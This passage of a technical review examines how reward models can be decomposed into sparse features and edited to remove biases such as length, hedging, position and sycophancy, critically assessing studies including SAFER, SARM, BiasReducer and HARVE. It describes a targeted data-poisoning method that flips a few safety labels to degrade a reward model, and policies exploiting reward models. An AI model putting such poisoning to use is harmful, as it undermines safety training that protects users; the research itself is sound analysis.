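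Unlike "love" and "freedom", length varies in nearly every training pair, so the data should largely determine how much it counts. The three 8-billion-parameter reward models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough check. Two are Skywork-V2 models trained on the same data from different starting models. One of these starts from the Llama family, as does the third model, which AllenAI trained on different data.

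The two Llama models differ much more than the two Skywork models in how heavily they penalize verbose solutions and how they score agreement with mistaken users, which suggests that the preference data mattered more than the pretrained model. This is only weak evidence, because the developers' training methods also differ. All three models penalize hedging heavily and by similar amounts. That penalty could come from something common to most preference datasets or to most language models, and this comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

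## Can the score be broken into named features?

Researchers can rewrite a reward model's score as a sum of contributions from features, and changing some of those features moves the score as expected. The features' names are less reliable. A language model usually writes them after reading a few texts in which the feature is active. Several published names do not fit the evidence printed beside them.

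The statement that a reward model has a politeness feature that raises the score contains three claims. The first is that something in the model's internal state varies with politeness, which researchers can show by comparing polite and rude texts. The second is that it tracks politeness itself and not, for example, the longer sentences that polite replies tend to have. Checking this requires texts that differ only in politeness. The third is that the score would change if the feature did. To test that, researchers have to change the feature and score the text again.

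### The score as a sum

Replacing h in r = w·h + b with a sparse autoencoder's sum of features, plus whatever that sum misses, gives

r = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + c

where each f is a feature's activation, each d is its direction, e is the reconstruction error, and c collects the constants. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this decomposition. Each coefficient w·d is the same for every text, so only the activations and the error vary.

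The made-up example below has three features and two responses to the same prompt.

| | Coefficient | Activation in A | Adds to A | Activation in B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Apology | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Bullet points | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Constants | | | 0.2 | | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.4 | | −0.1 |
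| Score | | | 2.1 | | 1.7 |

Bullet points are the most active feature in A, but the instructions feature adds more to its score. Without the error, the features and constants would put B ahead by 1.8 to 1.7, but the reward model scores A 0.4 points higher.

Ordinary autoencoder training does little to prevent this, because it penalises errors in every direction equally, and only errors along w affect the score. Beigi and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, λ(w·e)², for errors along w. They decompose a new reward model, which they train to tell a policy's responses after RLHF from its responses before. Its scores correlate at 0.89 or more with those of the reward model used in the RLHF. To find features that the policy exploits, they look for those that add unusually much to the score on known examples of the exploit, so someone must already have noticed the exploit.

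The sum is exact only if the autoencoder decomposes the state that the reward head reads. For a feature in an earlier layer, w·d does not give its effect on the score, because every later layer can respond to the feature before the head reads the state.

Late layers may also be harder to decompose. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs used autoencoders at six depths of a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model based on the older language model GPT-J. Reconstruction was poor at layer 20, the latest of the six. Riggs suggests that the later layers of a reward model might not be sparse sums of features.

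### Safety features as a guide to the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the training pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to the states three quarters of the way through each network. They ranked the features by

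s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is a feature's total activation on the chosen responses, and h⁻ is its total on the rejected ones. C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then read texts that activated the top features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The team kept 32 features rated 5.

The team used these features to give every training pair a safety score. For each response, they added up the activations of features with positive s, subtracted the activations of features with negative s, and divided by the number of tokens. The pair's safety score is the chosen response's result minus the rejected response's result. To poison the data, they swapped the labels of the pairs with the highest safety scores and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the Safety and Chat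 sections of RewardBench.

| Labels swapped | Pairs selected by | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | SAFER | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% | Chance | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% | Reward model's score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% | SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping about 500 of 102,000 labels lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by 9 points and left its chat accuracy almost unchanged. Selecting pairs by the reward model's score gap also lowered safety accuracy, but it lowered chat accuracy more. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the pairs directly, swapping 5% of the labels barely affected safety accuracy, which stayed at 91.9%.

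The benefit of cleaning the data was less clear. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the 1B model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the 3B model. These gains amount to about 14 and 12 of the safety section's 740 items, and 4% was the best of five removal rates. The other rates also helped a little at both sizes, so the benefit is probably real, but removing pairs at random left the 1B model's accuracy anywhere from 91.2% to 93.0%.

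The poisoning results show that the selected features identify influential pairs, but not that the features' names are right. All the training comparisons were about safety, so any features that separated chosen from rejected responses might have identified the same pairs. Repeating the experiment with features that had equally large s but a low safety rating would test this.

They also don't show that the score depends on the features, because the team changed the data, not the features. Shi and colleagues addressed this in a small additional test, multiplying the activation of one safety feature by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The chosen responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 for safety and 0.02 for chat. The score therefore does respond to this feature, at least when its activation is far above normal. The tiny effect on chat is unsurprising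 if the feature is rarely active there, because multiplying an activation of zero changes nothing.

### Building the score from features

A reward model can also compute its score directly from the features. SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, keeps only the lower half of a Llama 3 model. An autoencoder's encoder turns the last token's state at the middle layer into feature activations, and a linear head adds them up:

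r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Each z is an activation and each w is the head's weight for that feature. The sum is exact because whatever the encoder drops never reaches the head. It is still long, since SARM allows 144 features to be active at once in the version based on a 3-billion-parameter model and 192 in the version based on an 8-billion-parameter model.

The encoder was trained on ordinary text and then frozen, but the layers below it kept changing during preference training. A feature could therefore end up responding to different texts than it did at first. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues name each feature using texts that activate it in the finished reward model.

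The 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for the Skywork 8B model trained on the same pairs and 72.3% for GPT-4.1 acting as a judge. Gaps this small could be due to chance, and the 8B Skywork-V2 model, which was not in that comparison, does much better than SARM. The result suggests that a score built from sparse features need not be less accurate.

Accuracy is weak evidence that the features mean anything. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered accuracy only to 68.4%. The layers below can learn to send useful information through almost any set of directions, including ones that no one could name.

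*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an even closer comparison. It keeps the language model frozen and selects 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. A small nonlinear network computes the score from the state's dot products with these 256 directions, so the score is not a plain sum of features. On three datasets about safety and truthfulness, SparseRM reached 90.2% to 94.4% accuracy with Gemma-2-9B. Random directions reached 88.0% to 93.0%, at most 2.9 points behind on any dataset. The selected directions help a little, but most of the information is available without them.

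SARM also provides some evidence about how many layers a reward model needs to compute its score. In versions built on a 28-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, RewardBench 2 accuracy was 36.2% with the encoder at layer 7, 53.6% at layer 10, 62.5% at layer 14 and 62.9% at layer 28. Half the layers are therefore enough to compute a score about as accurate as the whole network's, if training requires it. An ordinary reward model has no such constraint and may still compute its score later.

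To test whether they could control the score, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature that best separated chosen from rejected safety responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the correct responses to RewardBench 2's safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. Under the formula, changing the weight must change the score of any response that activates the feature, so the test mainly shows which responses do. The other scores were pooled across all domains, which could hide a change in a small group. For example, if the feature detects refusals, a larger weight would also reward refusing harmless requests, and the pooled plot might not show it.

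### Do the names fit?

SAFER's top-ranked feature shows that a feature's name can be misleading. GPT-4o described it as a feature for content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its s of 0.59 means its total activation was at least 3.8 times as high on the chosen responses as on the rejected ones, and the chosen responses were mostly the safer ones. It may detect responses that discuss such material in order to refuse or criticise it. Another feature is named "harmful or unsafe content" and is on the team's list of features linked to unsafe behaviour, but according to both the GPT-4o and human descriptions, it is active in text about avoiding violence and showing respect.

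The rating scale makes this confusion likely because it gives a 5 to both unsafe content and refusals. GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings for more than 80% of 500 features, but the ratings measure how relevant a feature is to safety, not whether it represents unsafe content or a refusal.

SARM has similar problems. One of the three texts printed for its "ethical considerations" feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The label "polite endings" would fit that text better, and because SARM reads only the last token, endings could matter a lot. One sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

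Features chosen because they separate good from bad responses may also reflect something other than quality, since the two groups usually differ in several ways. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's states during high-reward and low-reward reasoning. A small set of features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means overlapping ones). This separation alone doesn't show that the features represent good reasoning.

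The features mostly tracked whether the solution was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section were together enough to rank a high-reward text above a low-reward one 70% of the time. An autoencoder that had not been trained on texts selected by reward found no features that separated the groups. The study examined a language model's states, not a reward model's, but SAFER and SparseRM select features by the same kind of contrast.

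Matched texts reduce the risk. Sun and colleagues look for SteerRM's formatting features by comparing responses written in different formats. BiasReducer, covered in the next section, learns its features with supervision.

### Testing ArmoRM's labels

ArmoRM's 19 ratings had names before training began, so no one had to guess the names from examples. It is still unclear whether each rating measures what its name suggests. A 2026 blog post tested this by checking how often each rating was higher for the response that people preferred. A rating passed if it was higher for the preferred response in at least 65% of pairs and the gap was statistically significant.

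Only one of the 19 passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 passed on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. The post concludes that the data used for an audit can determine its outcome.

The 65% threshold makes the HH-RLHF result look worse than it is. The preferred response had the higher truthfulness rating in 59.9% of pairs, which is below the threshold but well above chance for 800 pairs. These were the first 800 pairs in the dataset, not a random sample. If most of them came from the part where people chose the less harmful reply, the 42.9% for helpfulness would not be surprising, because the safer reply is often less helpful.

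A verbosity rating should identify the wordier response whether or not people like it, so predicting preferences is also the wrong test of a rating's name. ArmoRM's verbosity rating favoured the preferred response in only 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs. But on 200 HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, it was higher for the wordier response 95% of the time, which supports its name. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness rating was higher for the more helpful response 67% of the time. Several ratings with other names did slightly better, although the differences are small for 200 pairs.

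Some of the names the post tests, including engagement, relevance and depth, are not on the list of 19 that ArmoRM's developers published, so the post may have attached the wrong names to some of the outputs. The helpfulness and verbosity results are more reliable because both names are on the list. But ArmoRM learned them from ratings in the first HelpSteer dataset, so HelpSteer2 is not a fully independent test.

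### Damaging one quality at a time

ProbeRM's test is better suited to checking whether the names fit, because it changes the text in a known way. Wang and colleagues took 200 good responses and had a language model make five damaged versions of each, one for every quality that ProbeRM rates. Human reviewers checked and corrected the edits so that each mainly harmed the intended quality. The table shows how often the matching rating fell, and by how much on its 1-to-5 scale.

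| Damaged quality | Average fall in its own rating | Pairs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 88.0% |
| Compliance with instructions | 0.633 | 95.5% |
| Clarity | 0.929 | 100% |
| Coverage | 0.140 | 87.5% |
| Fidelity to context and tone | 0.174 | 100% |

For every kind of damage, the matching rating fell more than the other four. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the ratings distinguish the five qualities.

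The ratings are not fully separate, though. Edits targeting clarity lowered the clarity rating by 0.929 and the compliance rating by 0.858. Edits targeting compliance lowered the compliance rating by only 0.633. This contradicts the paper's claim that each probe reacts most strongly to damage to its own quality.

Some overlap is reasonable because ProbeRM's definition of compliance includes following instructions about structure and format, which a muddled response may break. The clarity edits may also have been more severe than the others, since the severity of the five kinds of damage wasn't measured on a common scale.

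The sizes of the falls also matter, because ProbeRM's score is the mean of the five ratings. Damaging accuracy lowered the score by at most 0.153 points, since no rating fell by more than that. Damaging clarity lowered it by about 0.36 through the clarity and compliance ratings alone. Unless the other three ratings rose, unclear writing lowered the score more than twice as much as factual errors did. The accuracy rating may track accuracy but respond too weakly to keep a well-written wrong answer from scoring high.

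A second analysis supports the names. Wang and colleagues removed from each ProbeRM rating the part that the other four could predict. They did the same to the ratings by the two large language models that ProbeRM had learned from. What remained of each ProbeRM rating still correlated best with what remained of the models' rating of the same name, at 0.59 to 0.79. This shows that ProbeRM's ratings match how those models use the names, which may differ from how people use them.

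### Removing a feature and editing the text

Riggs's older experiments combined changes to the text with changes to the features. Riggs started with the 2,000 HH-RLHF pairs that had the largest score gaps, used gradients to get a rough estimate of each feature's effect, then removed the 300 most promising features in a layer one at a time and rescored the texts. One feature seemed to respond to "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of a response containing the phrase from 4.79 to 6.02 and did not affect the other response in the pair, where the feature was inactive.

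Riggs also wrote new responses to test the feature names. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did having the assistant admit a mistake and tell the user they were right. Web addresses lowered the score so much that a response with a made-up link scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris. The reward model was weak even for its time, so newer ones may not score responses this way.

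If a feature fully accounted for such an effect, removing it would give the edited and unedited responses the same score, but this seldom happened. Removing three features for admitting a mistake lowered the inflated score, but not to its original level. Removing the five strongest features for web addresses also left a gap. Other features may account for the rest of the effect, or it may lie in the part of the state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A suitably named feature can therefore affect the score and still account for only part of how the reward model responds to the property in its name.

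## Can a cue be removed at the readout?

Editing only the reward head can remove much of the effect of some cues, and usually reduces general accuracy only slightly. It works well for hedging phrases and less evenly for length and answer position. It works badly for agreement with the user, because an edit that lowers the score for agreeing with a mistake also lowers it for agreeing with a correct suggestion. Some of the largest published gains come from tests where the better answer never has the cue, and a model can do well on those by penalising the cue instead of ignoring it.

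### One edit written two ways

Nulling removes from an internal state its component along a chosen direction. If p is a direction of length 1, the nulled state is

h′ = h − (p·h)p

The alternative is to leave the state alone and remove the same direction from the head:

w′ = w − (w·p)p

The two edits always give the same score, because

w·h′ = w·h − (w·p)(p·h) = w′·h

For example, with w = (2, 1), h = (4, 3), p = (0.6, 0.8) and the constant b left out, the original score is 11. Since w·p = 2 and p·h = 4.8, either edit subtracts their product, 9.6, and leaves 1.4. Nulling changes the state h to (1.12, −0.84), and editing the head changes w to (0.8, −0.6).

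The fall from 11 to 1.4 matters only in comparison with other responses to the same prompt. A second response with the state (3, 1) would go from 7 to 1.8, so it would now score higher than the first. For responses A and B, the edit changes the score gap by −(w·p) times p·(h_A − h_B). The edit has no effect on the ranking if p is at right angles to w, or if the two responses do not differ along p.

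An edited head needs no extra computation, since the model is still an ordinary reward model with a different weight vector. But the layers below the head run as before, so the edit can only reweight what the final state already contains. The equivalence between editing the head and nulling a direction holds only for that final state. Nulling a direction in an earlier layer changes the input to every later layer, and in general no head edit can reproduce that.

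### Length

Fein and colleagues tried nulling on the five reward models whose biases they had measured. For length, p is the difference-of-means direction from concise to verbose correct solutions to the same GSM8K maths problems.

Full nulling must give verbose and concise solutions exactly the same average score on the examples used to build p, because p is parallel to the difference between the two groups' average states. The experiments show whether this also holds for new examples and what else the edit removes.

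The table shows how much more often each model picked the correct solution over a wrong one when the correct solution was verbose than when it was concise. A model without a length bias would score 0.

| Reward model | Before nulling | After nulling |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
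| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The four newer models' accuracy on concise solutions changed by no more than a point. The Skywork-V2 Llama model improved only slightly on verbose solutions, and the improvement was not statistically significant. After the edit, DeBERTa, which had relied on length, picked the correct solution about 46% of the time whether it was concise or verbose.

The same edits had mixed effects on RewardBench 2, which has much more varied prompts. DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, but in the four newer models it rose by 0.01 to 0.07. Fein and colleagues expected this rise, because these models penalise padded maths solutions and removing the penalty raises the scores of long responses. The correlations were already positive, though, so the edits moved them further from zero. The test doesn't measure how much of the remaining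 correlation reflects better content, so it can't show whether this change is an improvement.

A length direction also seems to depend on the data used to build it. For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, the team built new directions from the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each prompt instead of reusing the maths directions. The new directions reduced the average size of the correlation within each prompt from 0.10 to 0.04.

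### Hedging, stated confidence and position

Nulling worked best on hedging. Before nulling, hedging a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points; afterward, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The test answers used the same wording as the answers that defined the direction, so this result is close to what follows from the algebra alone.

Before nulling, the Skywork-V2 Llama model almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer on MMLU exam questions, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After nulling, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% on those it got wrong. The blanket penalty had hidden a weaker, more sensible preference for directness when the model's own judgement was right. The other models showed the same kind of difference on all four datasets, although its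 size varied.

There is also some evidence that the hedging edit works on ordinary text. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases in which the edit changed a model's choice on RewardBench 2 and asked GPT-5.1 to rate the uncertainty in each response from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, so the edit moves choices in the intended direction, but modestly.

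For stated confidence, the team nulled directions linked to the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They also varied α, which scales the component that nulling subtracts. Setting α to 1 removes the component completely, and values above 1 reverse it. The table shows the correlation between a model's preferred confidence label and whether its answer was correct.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
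|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full nulling doubled the correlation in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and cut it by more than half in the two Llama models, where the direction apparently carried information about whether the answer was right. No single strength of nulling suits every model, so a developer would need labelled examples to choose one for each model.

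Fein and colleagues also classify position bias as easy to remove, but their evidence comes mostly from DeBERTa. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For the Skywork-V2 Llama model, it rose from 7.6 to 7.7, and for the smallest Qwen model, it fell from 17.2 to 16.0.

### What the edits cost

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit, and also to 69.3% when the team combined the edits for length, position, hedging and stated confidence. Fein and colleagues call the edited models non-inferior, meaning here that a loss of 5 points or more is unlikely. This margin is generous because they put the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard at about 5 points. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points from the length edit, which could matter to someone choosing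 between models.

The average includes DeBERTa, which had the largest drop in length correlation but ranked responses almost at random both before and after. Its accuracy was already low, and fell from 26.4% to 24.2%.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. In one Skywork-V2 model, the hedging edit shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points, but accuracy hardly changed. Other directions must therefore have carried enough information to rank most responses the same way. Anything tuned to the old scale, such as a fixed penalty for unfinished responses, would still need adjusting.

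### Detecting a cue and editing it

Nulling needs someone to choose the cue in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) describes a method that learns edits for seven cues once, then picks among them for each new dataset. The cues are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

BiasReducer first learns a detector for each cue. It trains an encoder and decoder, much like a sparse autoencoder, on the differences between the final states of preferred and rejected responses. But it reserves one coordinate for each cue and trains it to follow a measurement of the text, such as the difference in word count. For most cues, training also uses rewrites that add or remove the cue to set the direction in which the coordinate should move. One more coordinate absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, for much the same reason that RATE compares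 two rewrites with each other.

On held-out data, the coordinates correlated with their text measurements at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching features of an ordinary autoencoder. A correlation of 0.55 is only moderate, so the coordinates' names describe them loosely.

Knowing how to detect a cue is not enough to know which direction to remove. Suppose a final state has two coordinates and the length detector's output, z, is the first. In real text, longer answers also tend to have a higher second coordinate, which rises by 2 on average when z rises by 1. If w = (0.1, 1), each extra unit of z comes with an average of 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 more points of score, 2 of which come from the second coordinate.

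Removing the detector's own direction, (1, 0), changes w to (0, 1). This barely weakens the link between score and length, because an extra unit of z still adds 2 points. To break the link, the edited head has to be at right angles to (1, 2), the direction in which states move as length changes. Removing that direction gives w′ = (−0.32, 0.16), and an extra unit of z then adds −0.32 + 0.32 = 0 points.

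BiasReducer estimates this direction as a covariance, which measures how each coordinate of the state varies together with the detector's output:

C = Cov(h, z)

The covariance between score and cue is w·C, so it becomes zero when the head is at right angles to C. The edit is

w′ = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C

which at λ = 1 is the nulling edit with C scaled to length 1. The difference of two group means is also a covariance direction, for a cue that is simply present or absent, so Fein and colleagues' edits belong to the same family.

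The choice of direction made a large difference. Removing the decoder's vector for a cue, the usual choice of direction for a dictionary feature, raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. Removing covariance directions instead raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

A covariance direction also has a drawback, because it includes everything that tends to accompany the cue. In the example, the weight on the second coordinate fell from 1 to 0.16. If that coordinate measured the number of relevant facts, the edit would have removed most of the reward for them.

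In the team's experiments, edits estimated from differences between paired responses gained 2.3 points on one benchmark and lost slightly on the other two. This is hard to explain, because a reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt, so those differences should be the best data for estimating C. The successful directions came from individual responses, which also vary because some topics get longer answers than others. C may therefore capture something broader than the named cue.

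### Choosing edits without preference labels

BiasReducer sets the strength λ for each cue using 13,172 held-out pairs from the Skywork data. It picks the value that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on those pairs by more than 2 points.

For a new dataset, it ranks the cues by how strongly the original score varies with each cue and, separately, by how much the edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. This uses the responses and their scores but no human preference labels. One version applies only the top edit, and another combines up to four. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning column is for RRM, which trains the reward model further on augmented preference pairs.

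| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The combined edits gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The gains varied widely between models, from 7.4 to 35.8 points on Arena-StyleConflict. On JudgeBiasBench, fine-tuning beat the edits for two of the five models. Choosing edits for each dataset helped on two benchmarks but not on RM-Bench Hard, where the single chosen edit gained 6.2 points and always applying the edit that did best on the Skywork data gained 6.6.

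The first two benchmarks can't show whether an edit has gone too far. In RM-Bench Hard, the wrong answer always has the showier style. Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 human comparisons in which people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on it, even though it ignored the quality of the responses.

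With λ = 1 for every cue, one 8-billion-parameter model gained 22.8 points on RM-Bench Hard and 22.0 on Arena-StyleConflict. With the chosen strengths, it gained 9.2 and 8.4. These weaker strengths were chosen because the stronger edit would have lowered accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, the reward model's main job, by more than 2 points. Results on RM-Bench's Easy and Normal splits would help to show how much of the smaller gain is a real improvement.

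### Editing the head with the model's own mistakes

An earlier method, in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), takes its directions from pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. The team first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs. Most concern law and compliance, and were made by having a language model add one flaw to a good answer while keeping its length and structure. The flaws include invented court cases, a missing part of a legal test, and the removal of appropriate hedges such as "likely". The other pairs come from an existing benchmark of misleading answers.

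For each of eight reward models, HARVE targets the three or four kinds of legal flaw that the model handles worst. It takes the training pairs in which the model scored the flawed answer higher, averages the flawed state minus the good state, and does this separately for each kind of flaw. It then removes all the resulting directions from the head together:

w′ = w − αPw

where Pw is the part of w that lies within the space those directions span. Each direction came from about nine pairs on average, and a few came from only three.

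The team found that these directions have an average cosine of 0.24 with w, compared with −0.05 when they used all the training pairs. They concluded that the wrongly ranked pairs better isolate what the model rewards. But in a wrongly ranked pair, the flawed answer's state by definition lies further along w, so the average of such pairs must point partly towards w.

The same arithmetic explains the strengths the team chose, which ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. At α = 1, the flawed and good answers in those pairs get equal scores on average, so the strength must be above 1 for a model to prefer the good ones. At 2.50, the component in the edited head is 1.5 times as large as the original and has the opposite sign. HARVE therefore makes the model penalise these directions. That is reasonable if they represent real legal flaws, but it risks creating a new bias if they mostly represent style. These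 directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with a direction that separated long responses from short ones.

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted flaws, although the figures in their main results table average 24.0. The gain is large in either case. They also write that accuracy on the other flaws improved for all eight models, but in the same table it fell for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose for seven of the eight models, but the team used RM-Bench to choose α, so it is not an independent test.

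HARVE also beat fine-tuning on the same 157 training pairs mixed with general data. But the fine-tuning was light, with a frozen reward head and roughly 120 to 180 small updates. The comparison shows that editing the head can work better than brief fine-tuning when there are few examples, but it is little evidence about longer fine-tuning.

### Why agreement resists

Fein and colleagues built a direction for agreement from responses that gave the user's suggested answer and others that gave a different one. The table shows how often each model sided with the user, averaged over four datasets. The first pair of columns covers questions the model had answered correctly before the user suggested a wrong answer. The second pair covers questions it had answered incorrectly before the user suggested the right one.

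| Reward model | User wrong, before | User wrong, after | User right, before | User right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Across the five models, harmful agreement fell from 44% to 38% and helpful agreement fell from 51% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The AllenAI model did worst. On maths, nulling raised its harmful agreement from 76% to 89% and cut its helpful agreement from 96% to 28%.

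The score formula suggests that this happens because the direction separates agreeing from disagreeing responses whether or not the suggestion is correct. Nulling it therefore changes the advantage of an agreeing response by roughly the same amount in both cases. A good reward model should reward agreement more when the suggestion is correct. Removing one direction from a linear head can achieve that only if the final state already represents agreement with correct and incorrect suggestions differently along that direction.

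Fein and colleagues looked for such a difference while testing how many directions each bias occupies. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of final states, removed the direction it had used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The ranges cover the five reward models.

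| Groups to separate | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer positions | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Harmful and helpful agreement | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Hedging appears to occupy a single direction in all five models. Length mostly does too, but the smallest Skywork-V2 model still had an AUC of 0.77 for length after the first direction was removed, so one edit would leave much of that information in place.

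The table separates simple biases from complex ones less cleanly than Fein and colleagues suggest. They count a bias as simple if one direction can capture it, and they class style and agreement as complex. But style also drops close to chance after one removal, and its first classifier does about as well as the one for position in some models. The agreement row compares harmful with helpful agreement, whereas the direction they nulled separates agreement from disagreement, so the row doesn't show how many directions agreement occupies. It does help explain the trade-off, because in four of the five models even the first classifier could barely distinguish harmful from helpful agreement.

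### Penalising a sycophancy probe

Nulling subtracts (w·p)(p·h) from the score, which is a probe's output multiplied by a fixed number. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had earlier used a penalty of this form with more freedom in both parts:

new score = r − λS

S is the output of a linear probe for sycophancy that reads layer 16 of the reward model. For open-ended answers, the probe averages the states over all the response's tokens. No edit to the final head can reproduce S in general, because the middle layer and the averages contain information that the final state may have lost. The team set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward across responses to the same prompt.

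They trained the probe on about 400 examples. A probe trained only on matters of opinion learned to flag any agreement, even agreement that the earth is round. To avoid this problem, which Fein and colleagues later ran into, they added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and counted an answer as sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It may partly detect wrong answers, since every sycophantic answer in the film review set is also wrong, but a penalty on wrong answers would do no harm there.

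In their main test, Papadatos and Freedman asked for comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Choosing the highest-scoring comment made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion when the scores came from the unmodified UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and less when the penalty was added. Taste in poems has no right answer, so the test can't show whether the penalty also discourages helpful agreement. They leave the effect on general performance to future work.

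### Does BiasReducer succeed where nulling failed?

Liu, Miao and colleagues report that policies trained with an edited reward model were less sycophantic. This seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' result because the two teams measured different things. Liu, Miao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether each response flattered the user or endorsed a wrong or unsupported claim. This measure would not detect a loss of helpful agreement. By a similar one-sided measure, nulling also worked for Fein and colleagues, since harmful agreement fell on average in all five models.

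JudgeBiasBench has a sycophancy section, but the published results combine it with six other sections, so we can't tell how well the edited models did on sycophancy. BiasReducer's edit has the same form as nulling. BiasReducer may have found a better direction, but its edit can separate harmful from helpful agreement only if the final state already separates them.

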